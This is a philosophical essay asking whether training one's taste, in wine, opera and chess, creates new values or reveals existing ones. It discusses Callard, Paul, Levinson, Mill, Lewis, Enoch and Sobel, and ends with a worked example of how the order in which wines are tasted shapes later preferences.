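A defender of fixed tastes could answer that she wants social distinction, which is how Stigler and Becker explain fashion. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) adds two stocks of capital to the theory, one built up by a person's past experiences and the other by social influences. Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, treats even virtue as human capital, a means of getting other things. Using such explanations, an economist could describe almost any new value as a new means to an old end. Evidence can therefore count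 against a particular version of the model, but hardly against the general claim that tastes are fixed.

If the man wanted what opera offers all along, we might expect some sign of it before his training, such as turning up the radio whenever a tenor came on. If there was no sign, and he later makes sacrifices for opera that his other interests don't explain, a new value is the more natural explanation.

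### From sweets to chess

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives an example of a reward that leads someone to care about something new. An adult wants to teach chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn but badly wants sweets. The adult offers sweets for playing once a week and more sweets for winning, and plays so that a win is difficult but possible. The child agrees and plays to win.

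As long as the child plays only for the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that she will eventually find other reasons to play in the particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess requires. If she cheats then, she defeats her own purpose, because winning by cheating involves none of these.

MacIntyre calls the sweets an external good, because a child could get them in many other ways. The others are internal goods, which people can describe only in terms of chess or similar games, and can recognise only by taking part. He finds such goods in "practices", complex cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. Portrait painting is one of his examples, and fine cabinetmaking presumably also qualifies. An apprentice may begin for the wages and end up planing the underside of a drawer,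 which no customer will see. MacIntyre thinks she must also begin by accepting that established standards are a better guide than her own untrained judgement.

The drawer and the undetected chance to cheat are useful evidence, because in both cases the external reward is the same whatever the person does. If the child passes up an easy theft of the queen and loses her extra sweets, she cares about something besides sweets. (She may only be afraid of getting caught, so the chance has to be a safe one.)

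The child's love of sweets would have given her just as much reason to learn draughts or the violin, had the adult offered those instead. If nothing else about her favoured chess, learning to play created a new value. But few children start with no other attitudes that favour it. A child who already loves puzzles and hates losing has attitudes that favour chess over many other pastimes, and learning the game may make those attitudes more specific.

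### Callard's aspirants

Unlike the child, who did not plan to love chess, an adult who enrols in a music course may be trying to love music. This is puzzling if people can recognise a practice's internal goods only by taking part in it. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) presents the puzzle as a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it does not, she acquired it by chance or through other people, not by her own doing. Either way, it seems nobody can give herself a new value.

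Callard accepts that many deliberate changes are of the first kind, which she calls self-cultivation. She was once a vegetarian, and while visiting relatives in Hungary she decided that a good guest should eat what her hosts had cooked, and enjoy it too. She set about changing her appetite because she was committed to hospitality. Another example, from Jean Hampton, is an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and left Wall Street for clown school. Callard remarks on how little he had to learn. He is a clear example of someone revealing a value, or perhaps only obeying one.

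Her own subject is aspiration, in which a person works to acquire a value they do not yet have. In one example, Bill has never been a fan of classical music, but he takes a class, listens to one piece every night before bed and subscribes to the symphony. He does not expect music to relieve stress or make him look sophisticated, and it takes time and money from things he already cares about. He could say he is doing it for the intrinsic value of music, but this would sound unconvincing because he does not yet appreciate that value.

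Callard says that such people act on proleptic reasons, which anticipate a value they have not yet grasped. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names Jane. Jane wants a good grade and sometimes promises herself chocolate if she keeps listening, but she would refuse an easy way to the grade that taught her nothing about music. One side of her reason appeals to her as she is now and includes the grade, while the other reflects the music lover she is trying to become. Callard insists that these form a single reason. If Jane instead had two separate motives, a full love of music and a wish for a grade, she would already be a music lover, and it would be strange for her to take a beginners' class.

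To escape the dilemma, Callard argues that in aspiration the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. We usually assume the reverse, as when someone makes a resolution and later has to keep it. Jane's early efforts succeed or fail according to how well they approach the appreciation she will have in the end. This connects her two selves, so the change is not an accident, even though the new value does not derive from the old ones. On this view, Jane's present desires and ideas still cause what she does, and only the standard for judging them comes from her later self.

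In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that learning to value something is not a way of satisfying values one already has. If she is right, theories that start from what a person wants now and correct her reasoning could not derive a love of music from Bill's present desires.

Katsafanas doubts that aspiration needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and facing a challenge. As he kept at it, running grew easier and he began to enjoy things he had not noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue, until he loved running for its own sake. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and he gained more of them over the months. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she wants to understand why. Most people know no more than this about their goals, yet they still act intentionally.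 Someone can intentionally start an argument with a friend, for example, without seeing all the jealousy behind it.

This is a strong objection to proleptic reasons, but Katsafanas still gained a new value, since he came to love running, which he used to hate. His ordinary reasons explain why he kept running better than they explain what he came to value in it. His liking for challenge and fresh air favoured running over billiards, but not over rowing, so his case lies somewhere between specifying a value he already had and creating a new one.

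Bill's case is harder because Callard removes all the supporting interests. She still allows him an inkling of the value, and says that people usually appreciate such values in part. If an inkling counts as an earlier attitude, his training only develops an attitude he already had. Callard foresees this reply and answers that the aspirant stands on his early appreciation as one stands on the mud of a swamp. Her answer is persuasive only where the inkling is very thin. A vague sense that there is something in classical music does not favour Bach over Wagner, or counterpoint over orchestral colour. If Bill ends up treasuring counterpoint, his inkling supported a taste for some classical music, and his training produced the rest. Callard also assumes that the changes she discusses are improvements, so she does not explain how to tell a good teacher from one who drills waiters to love even numbers.

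### Can people judge a new taste in advance?

Callard's aspirant moves by small steps and can stop at any point. L. A. Paul instead considers people who face a choice, and argues that they cannot make it rationally by comparing what each option would be like. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* reduces the main part of her argument to two premises: a person can know what an experience is like only if she has had it, and she can estimate its value to her, even approximately, only if she knows what it is like. It follows that someone who has never had the experience cannot estimate its value. She then cannot use decision theory to choose, because that requires multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, and one of the values is missing.

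Paul's simplest example is the durian. Other people's descriptions do not tell a newcomer how the fruit tastes or how she will value the taste, so Paul calls the first bite epistemically transformative, meaning that it teaches her something she could not have learned without it. Other experiences, such as becoming a parent, are also personally transformative, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, because they change a person's core preferences. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul calls the resulting problem "doubly serious" because the person does not know what the outcomes are worth to her now or how her standards will change. One cup of coffee is at most epistemically transformative, like the durian, but ten years of serious music may be more like parenthood in changing a person's core preferences.

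Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reject the second premise. What an experience is like differs from what it is worth, since two people can taste the same sweetness and value it differently. A person can therefore have evidence about an experience's worth without knowing what it is like. They imagine a fairground closet that offers a very rare experience. Entry is free, and thousands of customers have gone in and all greatly valued it. Someone who has no idea what happens in the closet still has excellent reason to go in. Similarly, people who have never endured torture know enough to avoid it. Evidence also comes from watching what others do and from partly similar experiences.

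Even mixed reports let a newcomer estimate her chance of liking a food. If half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she can put her chance of enjoying it at 0.5 and decide whether to take the risk. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would prove too much, since almost any decision has some chance of leading to a new kind of experience.

They are right about the durian, and about any experience that doesn't change a person's standards. Testimony about opera needs more care because most of it comes from people who stayed, so a beginner should also ask those who gave up after the first season. Those who stayed may also have changed in ways that affect what they report. Bailey (2023) describes someone who would once have recoiled from birdwatching and now goes eagerly, because a change in her emotional outlook has changed how such things appear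 to her. Her enthusiasm is good evidence of how birdwatching seems to people who have changed in this way, but weaker evidence that someone who hasn't changed has reason to want the change.

Perfect information would not remove this difficulty. Suppose a woman now scores an evening of pop music at 6 and an evening of opera at 2, and knows for certain that after training she would score opera at 9. By her present standards she should stay with pop, and by her later ones she should train. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people in her position should consider both their present and future selves. If she gives each set of scores half the weight, a future of opera comes to 5.5, which is below pop's 6. If she gives her later scores 60 percent of the weight, opera comes to 6.2, which is above it. The result depends on the weights, and neither the durian nor the fairground closet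 helps her choose them.

People may also underestimate how much their standards will change. Arielli cites a survey by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson in which most of about twenty thousand people said their tastes had changed but expected their present tastes to last.

Paul suggests that a person can also choose rationally by acting on a preference for having new preferences. Callard objects that this reason is too general, because it supports emigrating just as well as it supports having a child. It would also support falconry just as well as opera, so it does little to connect the woman's later love of opera with anything she cared about before.

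Even if Paul is right that people cannot foresee the worth of a new taste, it does not follow that training creates a value. Someone who has loved big voices since he was a boy, but has never been to an opera, may have no idea what his first one will be like. He could still come to love opera for its big voices, which he already valued.

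## Why an untrained person should care what a trained judge likes

A listener who is happy with pop songs may have no reason of her own to try opera, unlike someone who has always loved big voices. If a critic tells her that opera is better, she can reply that she enjoys what she enjoys. In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's standard of taste. Even if we could identify Hume's true judges, whom later writers call ideal critics, it isn't obvious why their pleasures should guide anyone else.

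Hume gives two brief answers. The first is that all mankind will agree in esteeming a person of good sense and delicate imagination. This is a reason to admire critics, but people can admire critics without wanting to be like them, just as they admire mountaineers without wanting to climb. The second is that nobody can be satisfied with himself while he suspects that he has missed some excellence or blemish. Someone who feels this way already wants what a critic can offer, but the pop listener may not mind missing things.

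### From masterworks to critics to everyone else

Levinson's fuller answer, which *Social Aesthetic Goods and Aesthetic Alienation* (Cross 2024) sets out, begins with works of art that have passed the test of time. The best explanation for their having passed it is that they have an unusual capacity to give pleasure. Certain people can appreciate these masterworks to the fullest and prefer them to everything else, and these people turn out to have Hume's five marks. Since they respond so well to works of proven worth, their preferences among other works indicate which of those are most rewarding. Levinson compares them to "truffle pigs" that sniff out the richest pleasures for the rest of us. Anyone who wants such pleasures therefore has reason to follow these critics and to become more like them.

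The pop listener already wants to enjoy music, and the critics claim to know what music she could enjoy more. The argument therefore doesn't require her to adopt a new value first.

The first step assumes that works last because they reward people, but people may also enjoy works because others have admired them. Sackris and Larsen (2023), in *The Perniciousness of Higher-Order Evidence on Aesthetic Appreciation*, describe an experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in which over 14,000 people listened to songs online, rated them and downloaded the ones they wanted. Some participants chose without knowing what others had chosen. The rest were divided into eight separate "worlds" and could see how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. Different songs were most popular in different worlds, apparently because a few early downloads attracted more. An observer who saw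 only one world might have taken its consensus for a shared recognition of quality.

The same experiment gives Levinson some support. The songs that did best when people chose independently never did very badly in the other worlds, and the worst never did extremely well. Survival is therefore decent evidence that a work isn't poor, but weaker evidence that it is better than good works that people forgot. Homer's long success across different cultures is stronger evidence of quality than a few weeks of downloads, but we can't rerun history to see whether another poet would have taken his place. *Does "Great" Art Exist?* (Zahrádka, 2014) considers a more basic objection to the canon, that there may be no aesthetic judgements that apply to everyone.

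The next step assumes that critics' skill in judging masterworks carries over to other works. Han van Meegeren's forgery *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* casts some doubt on this. The Vermeer expert Abraham Bredius authenticated it, and admirers thought it among Vermeer's finest works. Fifty years later, the art historian Hope Werness found it astonishing that anyone could have made the mistake. By Levinson's argument, we should trust people like Bredius, since he knew the masterworks well. Sackris and Larsen suggest that expectation influenced both verdicts, because Bredius's contemporaries thought they were looking at a Vermeer and Werness knew she was looking at a fake. Still, one forgery doesn't show that critics are usually unreliable.

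Even if critics reliably find what rewards critics, the pop listener needs to know whether it would reward her. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010), which treats the standard as a way of predicting pleasure, says that inferring her enjoyment from theirs assumes people have similar capacities for enjoyment, clustered around a single peak. Jeffrey Wieand, whose view the essay opposes, thinks that people fall into different classes and can't change their tastes much. If he is right, the listener could learn from the critics' verdicts only what sort of taste she has.

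Suppose the listener scores an evening of pop at 6. After training, 70% of people would score opera at 9 and the rest would score it at 3. If she doesn't know which group she belongs to, her expected score for opera is 7.2, so training looks worthwhile. If only 40% would reach 9, her expected score is 5.4 and she should stay with pop. She can't tell which case she is in from the critics' enthusiasm, because critics are among the people who stuck with opera.

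Kieran (2008) argues in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* that we are unlikely to know reliably how even our own ideal counterparts would respond to a work, because refinement reshapes a person's aesthetic character and people draw on their own life stories when they appreciate art. Van der Berg's survey of the debate, *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, replies that ideal critics are supposed to determine what has aesthetic value, and needn't help anyone find it. This reply protects a definition of aesthetic value but gives up the guidance that would have answered the pop listener.

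### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill proposed a simpler test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). If almost everyone who has experienced two pleasures decidedly prefers one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is a pleasure of higher quality. Mill's judges need only experience of both pleasures, not a canon of masterworks. He thought they would rather be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagreed would know only his own side of the question.

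It is less clear that a refined taster still knows both sides. Ten years ago she enjoyed plain red wine, and now it bores her. When she says the leathery wine gives more pleasure, she may be comparing it with the plain wine as it tastes to her today, which isn't evidence of how much a novice enjoys it. Or she may be relying on her memory of the old pleasure. That memory could be accurate, but a little embarrassment at having been so easily pleased may also distort it.

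Mill's reply to a different objection makes his position harder to defend. He knew that many people who love poetry and ideas in their youth later settle for idler pleasures. He denied that they had chosen the lower pleasure over the higher, because he believed they had already lost the ability to enjoy the higher one. By the same rule, a taster who can no longer enjoy plain wine isn't a competent judge of that pleasure.

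Some people acquire a refined taste without losing the simpler one. A chef may cook elaborate dinners and go home to buttered toast, which she enjoys as much as she did at ten. She can compare the two pleasures better than the taster can because she still feels both. But her preferences may not support Mill's ranking, since she might prefer the elaborate dinner on most occasions and still refuse to give up toast for any number of elaborate dinners. Her example is a good reason to learn to enjoy fine food, provided that one can keep enjoying toast.

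### What refinement costs

Hume admits that a very delicate palate may often be "a great inconvenience both to a man himself and to his friends", but he thinks a delicate taste in wit and beauty is always desirable because it is the source of the finest and most innocent enjoyments. Yet he also thinks that ballads pain a listener who knows finer poetry, so delicate taste in the arts has a similar drawback. He would need to show that the finer enjoyments outweigh this drawback, which he doesn't try to do.

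Suppose a novice and an expert drink the same ten bottles. The novice enjoys each at 5, for a total of 50. The expert enjoys one at 9 and the other nine at 2, for a total of 27. The expert is the better judge, since she can pick out the one excellent bottle and the novice can't, but the novice has had nearly twice as much enjoyment.

The result depends on how often the expert gets to drink what she likes. If a share p of her bottles are excellent, her average is

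9p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 7p

which reaches the novice's 5 when p is 3/7, or about 43 percent. A sommelier with a good cellar might manage that, but a guest who drinks whatever her friends pour probably won't. Her friends may also pay some of the cost, if they notice her face when they open the bottle.

These numbers exaggerate the likely loss for real tasters. In the blind tastings that Goldstein and colleagues analysed, the gaps between trained and untrained tasters were small for both $10 and $100 wines. If training caused those gaps, a drinker would gain overall from training once slightly more than four in ten of her bottles were the $100 kind. A lower rating also may not mean less enjoyment. An expert who has tasted better wine may give a plain one a 2 because her standard for a good score has risen, yet enjoy it as much as a novice who gives it a 5.

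Sharper senses can have a similar drawback. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* considers women with four types of colour receptor instead of the usual three. A wall that looks evenly painted to most people might look to such a woman like patches of clashing shades. Other people paint walls to suit their own eyes, so her finer vision could leave her less satisfied with her surroundings.

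James Shelley uses the lost enjoyment to argue against the view that aesthetic value is just a power to give pleasure. As van der Berg presents the argument, this view can explain why it is bad for a novice to undervalue a great work, since she misses a pleasure. But it has trouble explaining what goes wrong when she overvalues a mediocre one, since she then gains a pleasure that the ideal critic lacks, and the critic would have reason to envy her if pleasure were all that mattered.

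A defender could reply that experiences can be worthwhile without being pleasant. Many people value the shock of seeing Picasso's *Guernica* and wouldn't trade it for something more pleasant. This is surely right about some art, and it may show that the comparison of 50 with 27 leaves out something that matters. But the pop listener was promised richer pleasures, so the defender must now explain what else makes the critic's experience worth having. If the only explanation is that ideal critics value it, she still has no reason to care what they value.

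### Would ideal critics all be alike?

A person might also hesitate to train her taste because of how training would change her. In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) imagines Oliver, who loves Proust, the painter Morandi and the band Radiohead, and doesn't much care for Mozart or Monet. An ideal critic called Oscar tells him that perfecting his taste could give him access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted but worries about losing his particular bond with the works he loves.

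In *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste*, Levinson (2010) had raised a related worry about his own ideal. He calls a person's full set of aesthetic preferences their aesthetic personality, and thinks it partly makes them who they are. But if ideal critics all prefer the best works, they have the same preferences, and people who become more like them become more like one another. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas describes it as a nightmare for everyone in the world to love the same things.

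Levinson offers three replies, which Riggle (2013) finds inadequate in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*. One reply is that critics who now agree will have different histories. For example, one critic may once have adored Puccini, and another heavy metal. Riggle answers that different histories make them different people but don't give them different aesthetic personalities, because Levinson defines an aesthetic personality by preferences, and a history at most causes those.

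Levinson relies more on the reply that critics can have different favourites among works of equal merit. Suppose two critics agree that a Warhol and a Motherwell are equally good, but one would rather look at the Warhol today. Riggle asks why this preference should count as part of her personality when it may be a passing mood. If it belonged to the critics' standard of merit, they would all share it, and if it doesn't, Levinson has to explain what makes it aesthetic. Hume's blameless variation suggests an explanation. A reader who has loved Ovid more than Tacitus for thirty years isn't in a passing mood, and she may love him for his tenderness and wit while granting that Tacitus is just as good. Riggle allows in a note that Levinson might use Hume this way if he revised his definition.

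The last reply is that critics will experience the same masterpiece differently because they bring different memories to it. Riggle objects that this again concerns something other than preferences. Even on a wider definition, he thinks, critics who agree about so many works probably have similar experiences of them, since their preferences are based on those experiences. He adds that if their experiences differed but all their preferences matched, nobody would notice the difference, so it would lack much of the value of expressed individuality. This last point seems too quick, because two pianists can both rank the same sonata above all others and still play it in clearly different ways.

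Riggle doubts that the challenge is genuine. An ideal can remain an ideal of its kind even when there are reasons not to pursue it. Believing only truths may be the ideal for belief even if a sick man would be happier with a comforting falsehood. In the same way, the loss of individuality counts against the ideal critic as an *aesthetic* ideal only if we have an aesthetic reason to be unique. Riggle imagines two people with identical tastes, one of whom has decided to study Schubert's piano sonatas. The other could make herself unique by choosing Brahms, but that seems a poor reason to choose Brahms. He also suspects that Nehamas's nightmare would be rather pleasant if everyone's love were sincere, since every room and every song would delight everyone. In reply, Levinson (2013) conceded that his proposals had some weaknesses and agreed that the problem might be less serious than it first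 seems.

On Riggle's view, the real danger for Oliver is losing his attachments, whether or not anyone else shares them. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote in his journal that the nature around his home was all the beauty he wished for, and that he did not envy the Italians their skies. Such love can make a person less interested in other beautiful things, while the ideal critic has to stay open to all of them. Training needn't destroy it, just as people who learn a second language usually keep their first. But Oliver can't be sure in advance that his attachments will survive, and a wider range of pleasures might not make up for losing them.

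Cross thinks that pursuing the richest pleasures can also separate people. In the American tradition of Sacred Harp singing, participants sit around a hollow square and take turns leading hymns, with no audience. Someone who came only for the most rewarding musical experience would be treating the other singers as a means to it, and would miss the good of making something with them. A trained musician who values the fellowship could still join in happily. But a critic who told the singers that a professional choir sounds better would give them little reason to stay home and listen to one.

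### Better wine and better for the drinker

Susan Wolf asks why it is better for us to read the better novel, and her question applies to all of these cases. As van der Berg reports, she grants that *Middlemarch* is better than *The Da Vinci Code* because of its complex structure, fine prose and subtle characters, but these qualities don't yet explain why reading it is better for us.

The taster who prefers the leathery wine may be right that it is the better wine, and her enjoyment shows that it can greatly reward at least one person. It doesn't follow that the wine is valuable for the novice. The novice would find it harsh now, and might never come to like it or have better uses for the years of practice. Anyone who claims that the wine's value for the novice is determined by what she would enjoy after ideal training must first answer David Enoch's question of why idealized responses should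 count for more than actual ones.

A novice has a better reason to care what a trained judge likes when it connects with something she already cares about. If she has grown tired of her usual wine, and her enjoyment of it has dropped from a 5 to a 3, it is useful to know that other people have found one they enjoy at a 9. If she hates spoiled wine, she should listen to someone who can smell the fault before she can. If she is content with what she drinks, a wine merchant who asks what she enjoyed last week will probably serve her better than one who sells her the bottle he would choose for himself.

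## Whether idealization discovers values or makes them

If years of training would lead a novice to love a wine that she now finds harsh, it matters to her where that love would come from. One argument traces it to the training and draws a general conclusion about idealized agents:

1. Training gives people distinctions that they could not draw before.
2. People come to value things along those distinctions.
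3. Their earlier attitudes did not settle how they would.
4. Training in taste is a fair model of idealization.

So idealization can create values. If that is right, an idealized agent may care about things that nothing in the actual person's outlook supported, which gives her less reason to treat the agent's verdict as her own.

The first premise needs only some true instances, and the non-musicians who quickly learned to hear very fine differences in pitch supply them.

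The second premise is also true of many people. But the argument supports a conclusion about idealization only if the new value comes from whatever made the person a better judge, and not from a teacher's praise or a famous label. Experiments on trained taste have not yet separated these influences.

### What the novice was already disposed to value

If a novice values red wine at 5 but can't yet tell two kinds of it apart, her attitudes determine only the average of their values. Something else about her might determine the value of each kind. Lewis, who defined value by our dispositions under ideal conditions, could reply that she was already disposed to value the leathery kind and only needed to become acquainted with it.

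Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* how Lewis filled in this definition. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't crave them does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when a person has imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means she imagines fully and accurately what having it would be like, though she needn't know every fact about it.

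Suppose that if the novice could imagine the leathery wine this well, she would want to be someone who loves it. On Lewis's theory, the wine was then already a value when she was calling it harsh. Over ten years of tasting, she came to the response she would have had at once if she could have imagined the wine perfectly.

Lewis thought that people investigating values ignore any possibility that values differ from what they are disposed to value, because "no such possibility exists". Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, questions whether people do ignore it. She suggests that someone may care a great deal about having extremely clean and neat surroundings and still doubt that such cleanliness has great value. A taster who has cared about vintages for ten years could likewise doubt that they have great value.

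Even if Lewis is right about value, the novice did not care about leather before she trained, just as the man who had never heard a fugue did not care about fugues. A follower of Lewis can accept that her love of the wine is new and that no earlier attitude supported it. He will deny only that the wine became valuable when she began to love it. Training gave her a new value, but on his view it did not make the wine any better.

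The reply from dispositions also has a problem with indoctrination. The waiter whose employer drilled him to love even numbers of glasses was already disposed, before his first shift, to love them if drilled. If any such disposition counts, the drilling revealed a value, and so does all successful brainwashing. Wet clay is likewise disposed to become a bowl or a plate, depending on the potter, but nobody would say that the bowl was in the clay all along. Lewis therefore needs to say which dispositions count.

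His condition of imaginative acquaintance works well for the waiter. Vividly imagining eight glasses on a table would not make the waiter want to care about even numbers, so it is irrelevant that he would care after drilling. The condition is harder to apply to wine. If the novice imagines the wine as it would taste to her today, she imagines something harsh. If she imagines it as it tastes to an expert, she has to imagine having the expert's palate, which came from ten years of particular bottles and teachers. Some of those teachers may have influenced the expert much as the employer influenced the waiter.

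Michael Smith appeals instead to good deliberation. Smith (2009) makes this condition more exact by requiring that the person be in a state that can't be criticized from the point of view of reason. This excludes indoctrination that relies on falsehoods or bad reasoning, as when an employer persuades a waiter that odd numbers bring guests bad luck. But neither loving nor loathing the smell of leather involves an error of reasoning, so we can't tell from Smith's condition which response a perfectly rational taster would have.

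Perfectly rational tasters might also disagree with one another. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) calls this failure to converge a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's, which appeal to how "we" would respond. Lewis was willing to let "we" cover fewer people where dispositions differ. Nolan explains that, in the extreme case, someone who talks about what is valuable may be speaking only for himself. Narrowing "we" deals with disagreement between people who have different dispositions, but not with one person who would come to love leather under one teacher and hate it under another.

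The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers another test, based on how the persuasion works. Under this test, it counts against an orator's influence if he could have convinced his audience of anything at all. The employer fails, since he could have drilled the waiter to love odd numbers. But many ordinary influences fail too. A woman who loves the town where she grew up would have loved a different town if her parents had moved, and few people would say she was brainwashed.

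The test also misses some troubling cases. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false claims or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. The effect depends on what the novel says, so a different novel would not have had it. An altruist who hears about this novel might think it dangerous, while its readers think it showed them the truth. If she reads it, she will agree with them, but that doesn't settle whether she should read it.

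### More information or a different palate

Training in taste resembles idealization that changes an agent's responses much more than idealization that only gives her new facts. Someone who learns that her glass holds bleach stops wanting to drink from it without needing any new feelings. A novice wine drinker can know the grape, the vintage and the winemaker's methods and still find the wine harsh. To appreciate it, she has to acquire new responses as well as new facts.

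Theories of a person's good have tended to move from the first sort of change towards the second. Shemmer (2011) traces this move in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. A theorist starts with what a person would want if she knew the facts about an option, then adds knowledge of the alternatives and enough intelligence to understand it all. But someone choosing between two films also needs to know how each would affect her, so the theorist adds experience of every life open to her. By then the idealized person may have little in common with the actual one. In one of Shemmer's examples, an uneducated labourer's idealized self has studied mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The idealized self's wish to tackle a hard problem is little evidence of what would make the labourer's life good.

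Training in taste is therefore a good model for theories that idealize agents by giving them new experiences, but a poor one for theories that give them only new facts. How much a theorist should idealize the agent depends on the reason for idealizing.

David Enoch argued in a 2005 paper, "Why Idealize?", that people who base value on our responses have no good reason to idealize those responses. As Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Enoch compares idealization to maintaining a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and a fresh battery wouldn't make it more accurate. Likewise, someone who thinks a wine's merit is independent of drinkers has an obvious reason to consult a trained palate, but someone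 who thinks drinkers' enjoyment makes the wine good has to explain why an untrained drinker's enjoyment doesn't count.

One possible reason to idealize is that idealized responses give more plausible verdicts than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many different theories could be made to fit the same verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another reason, which Lewis suggested, is that people already try to imagine something more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them, and they trust the result more. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that values exist independently of their responses and that imagination helps to detect them. He concedes that his objection has less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many of the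 theorists Enoch criticises presented their views in that spirit.

Sobel offers a reason to idealize that Enoch had not considered. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first flavour. They are trying to give her an accurate impression of each flavour. Nobody needs to believe that one flavour is really the best, and the test can be double-blind. Sobel argues that idealization gives a similarly accurate impression of the options in larger choices, which Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Without this forecast, a person wants the option as she falsely imagines it, and in that sense she does not want the option itself.

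Sobel also doubts that philosophers idealize to reach verdicts they have already chosen. A common complaint about fully informed agents is that nobody can know much about what they would want, so anyone who wanted to guarantee certain verdicts would have picked an agent whose desires are easier to predict.

This seems a good answer to Enoch as far as information is concerned. If someone has never tasted pineapple but would love it at the first bite, it is not arbitrary to say that pineapple would be good for her. But the answer does not extend to training. Rinsing away toothpaste lets the taster respond to the ice cream as she normally would, while ten years of wine classes change how she normally responds. A novice can know that the leathery wine would taste harsh to her tonight, and that she would come to love it if she trained for ten years, and still not know which response settles what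 is good for her.

Enoch argued that theorists who want a person's good to suit her as she is should stick to her actual desires. Sobel answers this worry about alienation by noting that people visiting a new town happily ask the locals where to eat, and that a parent who says "try it, you might like it" appeals to something in the child. Sobel is right, but the appeal depends on the child's present palate. A parent who said "eat it for ten years and you will turn into someone who likes it" would have a harder time persuading the child.

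Donald Hubin's view avoids the problem by relying only on desires that people actually have for things in themselves. On this view, as Sobel describes it, a diner's disappointment with a dish is a sign that she never wanted that dish for its own sake. The same approach suggests that all along she wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and that information only helped her find it. Idealization would then always reveal values she already had. But a wish that general can't explain why a trained taster treasures the flavour of leather and not that of smoke.

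Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remains. Dale Dorsey has argued that both critics and defenders overlook how different the roles of idealization in such theories can be. Taste supports Dorsey's point, because a good reason to give an idealized drinker more information may not be a reason to give her a different palate.

### Can one judge know both sides?

Some theorists would answer that the idealized drinker should have both palates. She would know the plain wine as the novice enjoys it and the leathery wine as the expert does, and could say which pleasure was worth more. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that theories requiring this much information are unworkable. In one of his examples, a judge who is to compare all the first kisses someone might have had must know what each would have been like. But after several of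 them, she can no longer experience a kiss the way someone who has never kissed anyone does. The pleasure of being new to wine seems just as hard for an experienced taster to recover.

gwern's *Against utilitarianism* outlines Sobel's argument, in which the judge could try to get around this in two ways. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, she knows too much to live the later ones as an ordinary person would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may give contradictory verdicts. She might say as a novice that no wine could be better than a certain soft red, then call the same wine dull as a connoisseur. Someone with neither palate would then have to choose between the two verdicts.

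Connie Rosati argued for a similar conclusion in 1995. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes as they were, so she can try both and compare them. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Rosati thought that to appreciate both lives fully, a judge would have to change so completely from one to the other that no independent personality would be left to prefer either. Kurt Norlin, reviewing her paper for the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, replies that she shows such a judge is difficult to imagine but doesn't prove that one is impossible. He adds that her argument applies only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options, and not to those that require her to know all that she is capable of knowing.

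Other critics think that Sobel set the standard too high. gwern observes that the argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, which no ethical theory could provide. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis gwern describes, suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Rough comparisons seem possible for someone like the chef who still loves buttered toast.

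The objection threatens theories that rely on an all-knowing judge, but it strengthens the comparison between idealization and training. If nobody can have every palate at once, an idealized drinker must, like every actual taster, have a particular palate that she acquired in a particular way. What she values may then depend on how she came to be idealized.

### The same four wines in two orders

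An invented case shows how much could depend on it. Suppose a drinker's taste in red wine is a point on a scale from 0 (lean and sharp) to 10 (rich and sweet). She starts at 5 and likes a wine more the closer it is to her own point. When a wine is within 3 points of hers, she grows used to it and her taste moves halfway towards it. A wine further away repels her, and her taste stays the same. Her course has four wines, at 1, 3, 7 and 9.

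| Lean wines first | Her taste afterwards | Rich wines first | Her taste afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine at 3 | 4 | Wine at 7 | 6 |
| Wine at 1 | 2.5 | Wine at 9 | 7.5 |
| Wine at 7 | 2.5 | Wine at 3 | 7.5 |
| Wine at 9 | 2.5 | Wine at 1 | 7.5 |

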